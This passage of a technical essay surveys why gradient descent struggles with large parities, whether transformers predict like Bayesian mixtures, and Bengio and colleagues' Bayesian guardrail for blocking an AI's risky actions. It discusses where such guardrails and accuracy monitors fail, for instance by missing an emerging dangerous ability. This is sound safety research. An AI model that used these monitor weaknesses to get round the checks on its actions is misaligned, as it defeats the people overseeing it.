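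These theorems apply only when the gradients contain small errors, which an adversary may choose, and the network processes each example separately. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that a network trained on one example at a time can in principle carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. But their network has a specially designed structure and starting weights, and ordinary training can miss an efficient solution that exists.

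### Experiments with small parities

When k is small, the averages do contain a usable signal. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They also varied the batch size, starting weights and loss function. For every combination, the networks learned the parity in at least 5 of 25 attempts at one or more of the four learning rates tested. Success meant labelling 8,192 fresh examples perfectly within 100,000 training steps. Transformers were less reliable and needed larger batches.

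The largest of these problems has only 27,405 candidate subsets, so a program could also have tried them all. The number of training steps grew roughly as a fixed power of n^k, close to the limit for statistical queries, and the growth became steeper for larger n.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues found that the weights had been moving towards the solution throughout. Random search is an unlikely explanation for the sudden rise, because it would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs did.

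A single ReLU neuron with equal weights shows how the gradient can distinguish the hidden bits from the others. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the k hidden bits. The gradient for bit i's weight depends on the average of the label times bit i, over the inputs that make the neuron active. If bit i is hidden, it cancels out of the product and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a parity of k + 1 bits. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the gradient is larger in magnitude for the hidden bits.

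With 51 bits, four of them hidden, the average has a size of about 0.0011 for a hidden bit and 0.00007 for any other. Roughly a million examples are enough to detect the difference. With 12 hidden bits, the difference shrinks to about 2 × 10^(−7), and detecting it takes about 2 × 10^13 examples.

The flat accuracy curve also means that anyone monitoring a model's accuracy for signs of a dangerous ability would see none until the ability was almost complete. The distance the weights had moved from their starting values would have shown progress much earlier, but that measure works here because we know what the network is learning.

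### Training on intermediate steps

Gradient descent can also learn large parities if the training data include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki gave a one-layer transformer 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. When the parity depends on 32 hidden bits out of the 64, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets. When they trained the transformer only on the final answers, it learned nothing.

Kim and Suzuki then added labels for 31 intermediate steps. The first 16 steps each give the parity of one pair of hidden bits, the next eight combine those results in pairs, and so on up to the final answer. At each step, the network has to find the right pair among at most a few thousand. The right pair matches its label every time and the wrong pairs match about half the time, so the gradient clearly favours the right one. The transformer solved the task when it received the correct results of earlier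 steps during training. When it had to use its own earlier results, mistakes accumulated and it failed. It succeeded after Kim and Suzuki added a filter that switches off the later steps until the earlier ones work.

The intermediate labels make the task easy because they reveal which bits the parity depends on. Whoever writes the labels must already know these bits, so the search itself is no easier, and someone other than the learner has already done it.

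*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that needs less supervision because the model develops its own intermediate tokens. The model is still guided by labels for shorter tasks, since it is trained on the parity of a few bits before moving on to longer ones. In the noisy case, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* uses worked steps to make tractable a problem that seems hard to learn from final answers alone.

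Human writing mixes many worked steps, in textbooks, proofs and computer programs, with answers given without explanation. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) models this with a mixture of long sequences, which give the running parity after every bit, and short ones, which give only the final answer. The worked steps may be part of why language models can learn so much from text. If so, skills whose intermediate steps nobody writes down should be harder for them to learn.

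### Why real tasks are easier

The parity results concern one family of training methods. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a limit on all efficient training methods in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992). Their network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Deciding whether any choice of weights labels every training example correctly is NP-complete. So unless P = NP, every efficient training method fails on some data that this network could fit.

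Practitioners avoid part of the difficulty by using networks much larger than necessary, which can fit the training data in many ways. But a large network can memorise thousands of parity examples and still be right only half the time on new ones. Success on new inputs must come from some structure in real tasks that large parities lack.

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, proposes that this structure is compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from steps that each take only a few inputs, with a limit on inputs per step that does not grow with the function's total number of variables. By his formula, approximating a generic smooth function of 1,000 variables to within 0.1 can take on the order of 10^1000 parameters, while a step with two inputs needs only about 100.

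Poggio also argues that every function a computer can compute in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because its program can be unfolded into a circuit of small gates. But this makes the property too common to explain why some functions are easy to learn. The parity of 32 bits needs only 31 two-input gates, yet Kim and Suzuki's transformer learned nothing from the answers alone. Encryption functions are compositionally sparse too, and their designers intend them to be unlearnable. Compositional sparsity explains why a network of reasonable size can represent a function, but not whether training will find it.

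Poggio's theorem on learning also requires the data to expose the small steps, as he thinks next-token prediction often does. This condition agrees with the experiments on intermediate steps, but it does not explain why real-world data expose so many of them. He predicts that developers could remove most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers with little loss of accuracy. If he is right, that would support the claim that trained networks have a sparse form, but it would not explain how training found it.

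Another measure, globality degree, fits the parity results better. It is roughly the number of input parts one has to look at together to learn anything about the answer. For parity this number is k, since any smaller set of bits is uninformative. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that it is still partly a conjecture that, in general, functions with a high globality degree need intermediate steps to be learned efficiently.

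### One-way functions and universal prediction

Better training methods could handle more kinds of data, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can handle every kind. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a generator that turns a secret seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Because the generator and its seed form a short program that outputs the sequence, Solomonoff's ideal predictor would learn to predict it after a limited number of mistakes, but an efficient predictor would never do noticeably better than chance.

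The connection also holds in the other direction. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can, in most cases, invert the function that maps a random program to its output. Given the data so far, the algorithm finds a program that could have produced them, and running that program a little longer gives a prediction. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin outlined this argument in 1990. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) summarises the result as showing that efficient prediction for most randomly chosen sources is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

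Their own theorem covers every source, including the worst case, under the stronger assumption that NP problems are easy on average. If a program of s bits generates the data in a reasonable time, their algorithm comes within ε of the true probabilities on all but a fraction δ of the rounds, provided there are at least about s/(ε²δ) rounds. For a program of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both 0.1, that is about a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

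Few theorists expect NP to be easy on average, and modern cryptography depends on it being hard on average. Noisy parity is probably one of the data sources that no efficient method can learn to predict.

### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a hardness result of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to argue that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance at picking a behaviour people might show.

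Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Hirahara, which shows that it is intractable to distinguish data sources where a small, efficient program predicts every label from those where no small program does noticeably better than guessing. An engineer with an efficient learning method could distinguish them by training on the source and testing the resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, the source would be of the first kind. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" whose errors cannot be kept small.

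Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies her method to an arbitrary data source. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on other sources, in which case there would be no contradiction.

He also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks known to be learnable. If we replace "human behaviour" with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, the argument implies that nobody can train a network to classify them, although researchers did so in 2012. It even implies that no method can learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The mistake is like calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-hard, when the formula might have only two literals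 per clause and so be easy to solve.

Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave the engineer better conditions than any real engineer has. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the engineer's task harder by requiring success on arbitrary data. One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour includes unlearnable parts, such as encrypting messages with pen and paper. But if the data include the intermediate steps people write down, the task may become easier, as learning parity does.

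Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. The objection does not show that human behaviour is learnable, and he does not claim that it is. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

### Inputs that break the pattern

What a network's success depends on matters more for safety guarantees than whether it succeeds. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, but bits 1 and 4 are equal in all the available data. A network that learns the parity of bits 2, 3 and 4 will be right on every training example and every test example from the same source, but wrong on every input where bits 1 and 4 differ.

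More testing on data from the same source cannot reveal this error. A guarantee for the network would require either assuming that bits 1 and 4 will always be equal or analyzing the weights to determine which rule the network learned. In a real task, nobody has a list of the regularities the network depends on, and an attacker may find and break one before the developer knows about it. Preferring simpler rules would not help here either, since both rules use three bits.

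## Transformers as approximate Bayesian predictors

When the data fit both the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 and the parity of bits 2, 3 and 4, a Bayesian predictor keeps both rules. With equal priors, each has a posterior probability of 1/2. On an input where the rules disagree, the predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each label, so the user can see that the data don't determine the answer.

Some researchers think transformers already make roughly Bayesian predictions, because doing so lowers their training loss. If so, ordinary training would be enough to produce well-founded probabilities.

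### Why log loss favours the Bayesian mixture

Language models are trained to minimize log loss. If a model gives probability q to the token that actually comes next, its loss is log2(1/q) bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three.

Suppose every training sequence comes from its own source, drawn at random from a prior. One sequence might record the tosses of one coin, and the next those of a coin with a different bias, which the model never sees. For any history of tosses, the Bayesian mixture averages the forecasts of all possible sources, weighting each by its posterior probability. Call its forecast for outcome y b(y). Since the sources really do come from this prior, b(y) is also how often y follows that history in the long run. A model that forecasts q(y) instead has an expected loss of

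Σ b(y) log2(1/q(y)) = Σ b(y) log2(1/b(y)) + Σ b(y) log2(b(y)/q(y))

The first sum on the right is the mixture's own loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two forecasts, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over histories gives

expected loss of the model = expected loss of the mixture + expected KL divergence

No predictor that sees only the history can achieve a lower average loss than the mixture. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) states that the mixture is also the only predictor that achieves this minimum. As training lowers a model's loss, its forecasts must on average move towards the mixture's, even though nobody has built Bayes' rule into the model. Whether they end up matching the mixture's depends on the model's capacity, the data and the optimiser.

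For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the mixture forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t tosses. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, for example, the posterior for the bias p is proportional to p^7 (1 − p)^3, and its mean, 8/12, is the forecast for heads on the next toss. We can therefore score a trained network against exact forecasts. In this example, a network that forecasts the observed frequency, 0.7, has an expected log loss 0.004 bits higher than that of the exact forecast. The difference is 0.08 bits for a forecast of 0.5 and 1.3 bits for a forecast of 0.99.

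The correct forecast depends on the prior. If every coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, the same ten tosses favour 0.8 by 256 to 1, and the forecast is 0.798 instead of 0.667.

Exact formulas like this are rare. Statisticians usually approximate a posterior with a long sampling run for each new dataset. Amortised inference instead trains a network once, with heavy computation, so that it can approximate the posterior for each new dataset with little further computation. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, warn that the network becomes less accurate when the data differ from the training conditions.

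### Tests against exact answers

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and older recurrent networks on sequences from random sources. Some sequences were the outputs of random computer programs, for which the ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. For simpler sources, in which the next symbol depends on the last few, the exact Bayesian mixture can be computed, and the networks came close to its loss.

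Later experiments compare transformers' forecasts directly with the exact Bayesian ones. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave a transformer with 2.7 million parameters a series of secret codes, each matching 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one to one. After the transformer has seen 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so the exact forecast gives each a probability of 1/5. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes and the training data contained only 100,000, so the network could not have memorised the answers. On new codes, its forecasts had an average KL divergence of about 0.0012 bits from the exact ones.

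In a harder task, a hidden state changes at random and the network sees only noisy observations of it. Agarwal and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.00016 bits and an average total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of 0.018. Both are small, but they are inconsistent, because a standard inequality implies that a divergence that low keeps the average distance below 0.015 on any usual definition. Each sequence in this task begins with a description of how the state changes, so the network only has to track the state, not learn its rules.

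*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) studies sources whose rules are unknown and tied together. In one of them, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair of values that change independently of each other. A predictor that works out the pairing needs far less data. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor loses 0.0378 bits per symbol more than a predictor told the source's parameters. Against the same baseline, the excess loss is 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing, 0.134 and 0.143 for two-layer transformers, and 0.040 for eight-layer transformers with more training.

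Feder and Urbanke's most informative test changes the source after training. They trained transformers on 64 symbols, each standing for a known pair of independent values, then shuffled the labels so that the two values were no longer independent. The Bayesian predictor assumes independence, so it can never fit the new source. They calculated that it would keep losing about 2.24 bits per symbol however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, it was losing 2.30 bits per symbol and the transformer 2.31. The transformer had therefore learned the Bayesian predictor's limitation too, and a longer prompt would not have helped either.

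The transformers also used indirect evidence only when it was relevant. When a symbol appeared for the first time, nothing in the sequence showed directly what tends to follow it. In a source where all symbols share a preference for certain successors, a transformer still saved 0.793 bits compared with a uniform guess. In a source without shared preferences, a transformer trained on that source saved less than 0.0005 bits. All these experiments used synthetic data and models with at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke also caution that matching a posterior's loss does not show that the network computes a posterior. For the coin, for example, a network can match the loss using only the two counts and the formula (h + 1)/(t + 2).

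Many applications need the posterior itself, such as the probabilities of different values for a drug's effect. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to read a dataset and output samples from the posterior over a statistical model's unknown quantities. They simulated the training data by drawing the unknown quantities from the prior, then generating a dataset from the model with those values.

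They compared the results with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but trusted sampling method, on 50 synthetic and 17 real datasets. They used a classifier to test whether the two sets of samples could be told apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. They used variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, as baselines.

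| Statistical model | Transformer, synthetic data | Best variational method, synthetic data | Transformer, real data | Best variational method, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear models | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The transformers did better than their rivals on this measure, but a score of 0.881 means the classifier could usually tell their samples from the trusted ones. On Wasserstein distance, they did worse than the variational methods for factor analysis on real data, though Reuter and colleagues suspect this result is a numerical artefact. The transformers' advantage disappeared for linear models with 20 or 50 unknown quantities, and their accuracy fell as the test data moved further from the training distribution. Each type of statistical model also needed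 its own training run, because changing the prior changes the correct answers.

### Do language models predict this way?

Nobody can write down the prior over the sources of the text that a commercial language model learns from. But researchers can still check whether the model's forecasts are consistent with each other, as any Bayesian predictor's must be.

After 7 heads in 10 tosses of the coin, the forecast for heads on toss 11 is 2/3. If toss 11 is heads, the forecast for toss 12 rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 8/13. The weighted average, 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, is again 2/3. This is the martingale property, which holds because imagining a toss provides no information and so should not change the forecast on average. A model that moved to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails would average 0.7, so it would have changed its forecast without new evidence.

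*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a clinical trial to explain why this matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest before deciding whether to stop the trial early. If the model's forecasts drift as it simulates patients, the decision depends partly on the drift.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models on sequences of coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short statements about symptoms and disease. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 more. They left that range more often when they generated 100 more. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on bell-curve data, and both models tested on medical statements failed. Falck and colleagues conclude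 that these models do not learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way.

Small errors accumulate, so a model can look nearly Bayesian on short sequences and fail on long ones. If a model has an independent 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is about 63%.

The most direct reply is *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), by Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, who accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian. For example, the order of tosses changes the models' forecasts, though it should not. Chlon and colleagues use the identity derived above to measure how much such failures increase log loss. After 256 examples from a two-outcome source, the log loss of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters was 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than a Bayesian predictor's. These figures were calculated after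 mixing a 1% uniform forecast into each model's own to avoid probabilities near zero.

With that much data, observed frequencies would do about as well, so the result is little evidence of Bayesian prediction. Short prompts allow a more useful comparison. After four examples, with forecasts averaged over different orders of the examples, the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequency. Chlon and colleagues also found that the counts drive the forecast. When they copied the part of the network's activity that carries the counts from one prompt into another, the second prompt's forecast moved more than 85% of the way to the first's. Copying random parts had almost no effect.

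The reply shows that a single forecast from real observations can be close to Bayesian. But in the clinical trial, the model has to continue from its own simulated patients, so Falck and colleagues' conclusion still stands for that use. Both studies used only models from 2024 or earlier.

Later stages of training can pull a model further from the mixture. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin tosses. Fan gives the formula for one common kind of tuning, which rewards good answers while penalising departures from the original model. The ideal tuned model gives answer y a probability proportional to

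original probability of y × exp(reward for y / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model forecasts heads with probability 2/3 and raters prefer that answer by a margin of β. After tuning, the forecast is 0.84, although the evidence about the coin is the same.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, separates two other sources of error. A transformer may lose information from the prompt that it needs for the forecast, or keep the information but use it wrongly in its last step. These two errors add up to its excess log loss. Chedid concludes that Bayesian guarantees proved under special assumptions do not automatically carry over to language models.

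### Does training sample from a posterior over networks?

So far the hypotheses have been sources that might have produced the prompt, and the network's weights have been fixed. A separate claim is that training picks a network at random from a posterior in which the hypotheses are the functions a network can compute and the evidence is the training set. Either claim can be true without the other. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, say explicitly that they are not claiming a posterior over weights.

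Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the claim about training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent. Their prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. If f fits the training set S, its posterior probability is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S. Functions that do not fit S have probability zero. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from many random starting points and counted how often each pattern of answers on a small test set appeared. These frequencies correlated strongly with the estimated posterior probabilities over several orders of magnitude. This suggests that the preference for functions that generalise well comes mainly from the network's architecture, and that SGD adds little. But for image data the posterior was itself an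 approximation, based on infinitely wide networks, and the match depended partly on the optimiser and batch size.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains why a posterior over networks would favour some solutions so strongly. A posterior gives more weight to solutions that occupy a larger volume of weight settings. Suppose the correct output is always zero and a model computes a × b × x, with weights a and b between −1 and 1. If its error is (ab)², the model is accurate whenever either weight is close to zero, and the settings with an error below one in a million cover an area of about 0.032. If the error were a² + b², both weights would have to be close to zero, and the area would be about 0.000003, roughly 10,000 times smaller.

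The theory measures this with a learning coefficient, λ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the volume of settings with an error below ε shrinks like ε^λ. In ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much smaller. After n examples, the posterior favours the solution with the smallest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

If one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's but its λ is 5 lower, the posterior puts more weight on the first solution until there are about 4,200 examples, and then on the more accurate one. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a very small network and found that the solutions the posterior switches between also shape the course of SGD training. That supports the analogy, but Watanabe's theorems are about the posterior and do not show that SGD samples from it.

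Training by gradient descent can give completely different results from the Bayesian posterior, as it does for large parities. If a network is big enough to compute the parity of 32 bits, that function has some prior probability w. A Bayesian average over networks would lose at most log2(1/w) bits in total compared with a predictor told the function in advance. This bound grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the precision of its weights, so the average would learn the parity from a manageable number of examples. Gradient descent would need far more examples because it works with noisy averages.

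Direct sampling gives more mixed evidence. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with an enormous amount of computation, to approximate the posterior for modern networks. The resulting predictions differed from those of ordinary trained networks, and were more accurate on familiar data but surprisingly poor on corrupted images. So posterior sampling may fairly describe ordinary training on images, but that description is not a theorem that could support a safety guarantee. The result on corrupted images also suggests that even exact sampling would not be enough to make a network safe on unfamiliar inputs.

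### Why no efficient network can match Bayes everywhere

Even ideal training could not produce an efficient neural network that gives accurate Bayesian answers to every question. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few others. It is not a kind of neural network. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

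The small formula used earlier shows why:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

If a fair coin toss sets each letter to true or false, the formula comes out true with probability 2/8, because two of the eight assignments satisfy it. For any formula, this probability is above zero if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so computing it exactly solves SAT.

Even a rough estimate of a probability can be hard to compute. Suppose we toss another 13 coins and learn that either the formula came out true or all 13 coins landed heads. Thirteen heads in a row is so rare that the probability that the formula came out true is above 0.999. If we add the two clauses that make the formula unsatisfiable, that probability is 0. With n variables and n + 10 extra coins, the probability is always above 0.999 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. An estimate guaranteed to be within 0.49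 of the true probability would therefore decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

A transformer of polynomial size runs in polynomial time. If such transformers answered all these questions accurately, they would solve SAT for every formula of a given length. Most theorists consider this impossible, however long the transformers are trained.

The evidence in this construction can be extremely unlikely. With 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, its probability is about 2^(−100), so a wrong answer adds almost nothing to a network's average loss. But some hard inference problems come up often under their own prior. In the noisy parity problem, with one label in ten wrong, the Bayesian mixture would eventually reach a loss of about 0.47 bits per label. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, every efficient predictor's loss stays close to one bit per label, and more training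 would not remove the gap.

### What an average leaves open

The log-loss identity could support a guarantee, but only for an average over the training distribution. Suppose that for one kind of insulin reading, the Bayesian probability of an overdose is 1/2 and a network puts it at one in a billion. The divergence on such a reading is about 14 bits. If these readings make up one in a million of the training inputs, they add 0.000014 bits to the average. Feder and Urbanke count gaps below 0.01 bits as close agreement, and this contribution is about 700 times smaller. An attacker who could choose the reading could cause the full 14-bit error every time.

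Even a network that matched the mixture exactly on every input would give probabilities that depend on its prior. Suppose a system has taken 1,000 actions of a certain kind, all harmless. If the prior treats every rate of harm between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the Bayesian probability that the next action causes harm is 1/1,002. If the prior instead gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that such actions are never harmful, and spreads the rest evenly over the same range, the probability is about one in a million. A rule that blocks any action with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of harm would block the next action in the first case and allow it in the second. In the experiments on synthetic data, the researchers chose the prior and could check its consequences. A language model's prior is implicit in its training text and later tuning, and nobody knows which of these two probabilities,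 if either, it would imply.

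## Bounding the probability of harm with a Bayesian guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the estimated risk is too high. A Bayesian probability of harm is an average over hypotheses, so it can be low even when one credible hypothesis predicts a disaster. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that instead estimates risk from the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

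Checking one action in one situation is a smaller task than verifying a network for every input, but the guardrail must repeat the check before every action.

### Which theories count as plausible

Suppose an AI proposes a dose of insulin for a patient, and the harm to avoid is dangerously low blood sugar. The hospital's data leave three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
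|---|---|---|---|
| The patient responds normally | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A kidney problem slows the removal of insulin | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| The glucose sensor is faulty and reads too high | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average risk, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 0.028. If the hospital blocks any dose with an average risk above 0.05, this one passes, although the real risk is 0.2 if the kidney theory is true and 0.9 if the sensor is faulty. Judging each action by the theory that gives it the highest risk would prevent such mistakes, but it would also block almost everything, because one can nearly always think of a theory under which an action is disastrous.

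Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior, divided by the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it, is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In the example, this ratio is 0.90/0.90 = 1 for the normal theory, 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.091 for the kidney theory and 0.01/1 = 0.01 for the sensor theory.

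With α = 0.05, the first two theories are plausible and the bound is 0.2. With α = 0.01, all three are plausible and the bound is 0.9. With α = 0.1, only the normal theory is left and the bound is 0.001, which is lower than the average. So the rule is cautious only if α is small. But if the patient responds normally, a guardrail with α = 0.05 or 0.01 blocks a useful dose whose real risk is one in a thousand.

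### The two theorems

A theory τ assigns probabilities to the observations and to harm. Both theorems assume that the designer can list the theories (the list may be infinite), that the true theory τ* is on the list with a prior probability above zero, and that the guardrail has the exact posterior.

The first theorem also assumes that the observations D are independent draws from one distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The posterior of τ* then tends to 1. Let τ' be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which is the kidney theory in the example. With probability 1, there is some number N such that after N observations

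P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ', D)

for any situation and proposed action x. The proof is short. Once τ* has the highest posterior, another theory can match or beat its product only by having a harm probability at least as high.

The theorem does not give a value for N, so a user cannot tell when the bound starts to hold. If the sensor is faulty, the bound of 0.2 in the example is wrong, and the theorem implies only that the sensor theory's posterior will not stay at 0.01 forever.

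An AI's actions also affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The second theorem allows for any sequence of observations. The posterior of τ* may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior. This is because, if τ* is true, the expected value of 1/P(τ* | D) never rises. With a prior of 1/3, this quantity starts at 3, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price. If a share that nobody expects to rise had more than a 5% chance of growing twentyfold, one could make money on average by buying it and waiting.

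It follows that if α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ the largest P(harm | x, τ, D) among the plausible theories

at every step and for every action the AI might propose. Suppose the three theories about the patient each had a prior of 1/3. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0167. A designer who chooses 0.016 excludes the sensor theory and gets a bound of 0.2. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which brings the sensor theory back and raises the bound to 0.9.

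To choose α, the designer needs a lower limit on the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory that is. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of 2^(−1000), so 95% confidence requires an α below about 5 × 10^(−303). A rival theory would then stay plausible until the data favoured the true theory by about 10^302 to 1. Some rivals would never be excluded because they agree with the true theory on all the data. One example is the theory that a drug is safe for everyone treated so far but fatal to the next patient. Keeping such theories can make the guardrail overcautious, and limiting this is the first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might help.

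### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a problem small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. In each episode, an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features are valuable, and an arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. Each reward also includes random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 2^10 (1,024) possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by assigning them equal probability.

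The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at the expected average reward of the best arm. An explosion ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. The experiment imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety.

Each guardrail blocked actions whose estimated risk exceeded a limit, and the experiment used 10,000 episodes per setting. One guardrail had access to the true theory, which would normally be unavailable. It allowed almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many when the limit was 0.1. Knowing the true theory cannot prevent this, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion between them. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about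 0.0004 per action.

With a guardrail that used the posterior average, the agent never exploded at low limits but often did at higher ones, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail. When α was near 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. It rejected very few actions when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The guardrail based on the first theorem, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as conservative as the one based on the second theorem with a low α.

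Only very small values of α give a useful guarantee. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. At larger values, the bound still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the safer actions. When the true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. In this experiment, the cautious rule had no clear advantage over the plain average except at settings where the agent could do very little.

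### Sampling theories with a trained network

The theorems take the posterior as given, but computing it is hard. The bandit has ten features and 1,024 theories, and with 100 features it would have about 10^30. Even a rough approximation of the posterior is NP-hard in general, as with other inference problems. The guardrail must also find the riskiest plausible theory before every action, and Bengio and colleagues expect the set of plausible theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. A weaker version of their second theorem avoids this set by dividing the largest product by δ × P(τ*). In the insulin example with 95% confidence, that gives 0.018/0.0167, or 1.08, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

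The plan is to use amortised inference. One candidate for the trained network is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to a given score. If the score of a theory is its prior times the probability it gives to the data, the network's outputs are samples from the posterior, and there is no need to compute P(d), the sum of these scores over all theories.

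Suppose the normal, kidney and sensor theories have scores of 90, 9 and 1. The network first chooses between "normal" and "something is wrong", and in the second case it chooses between kidney and sensor. The two theories under "something is wrong" have a combined score of 10 out of 100, so the network should choose that branch 10% of the time and then choose the kidney theory nine times out of ten. That gives the correct posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

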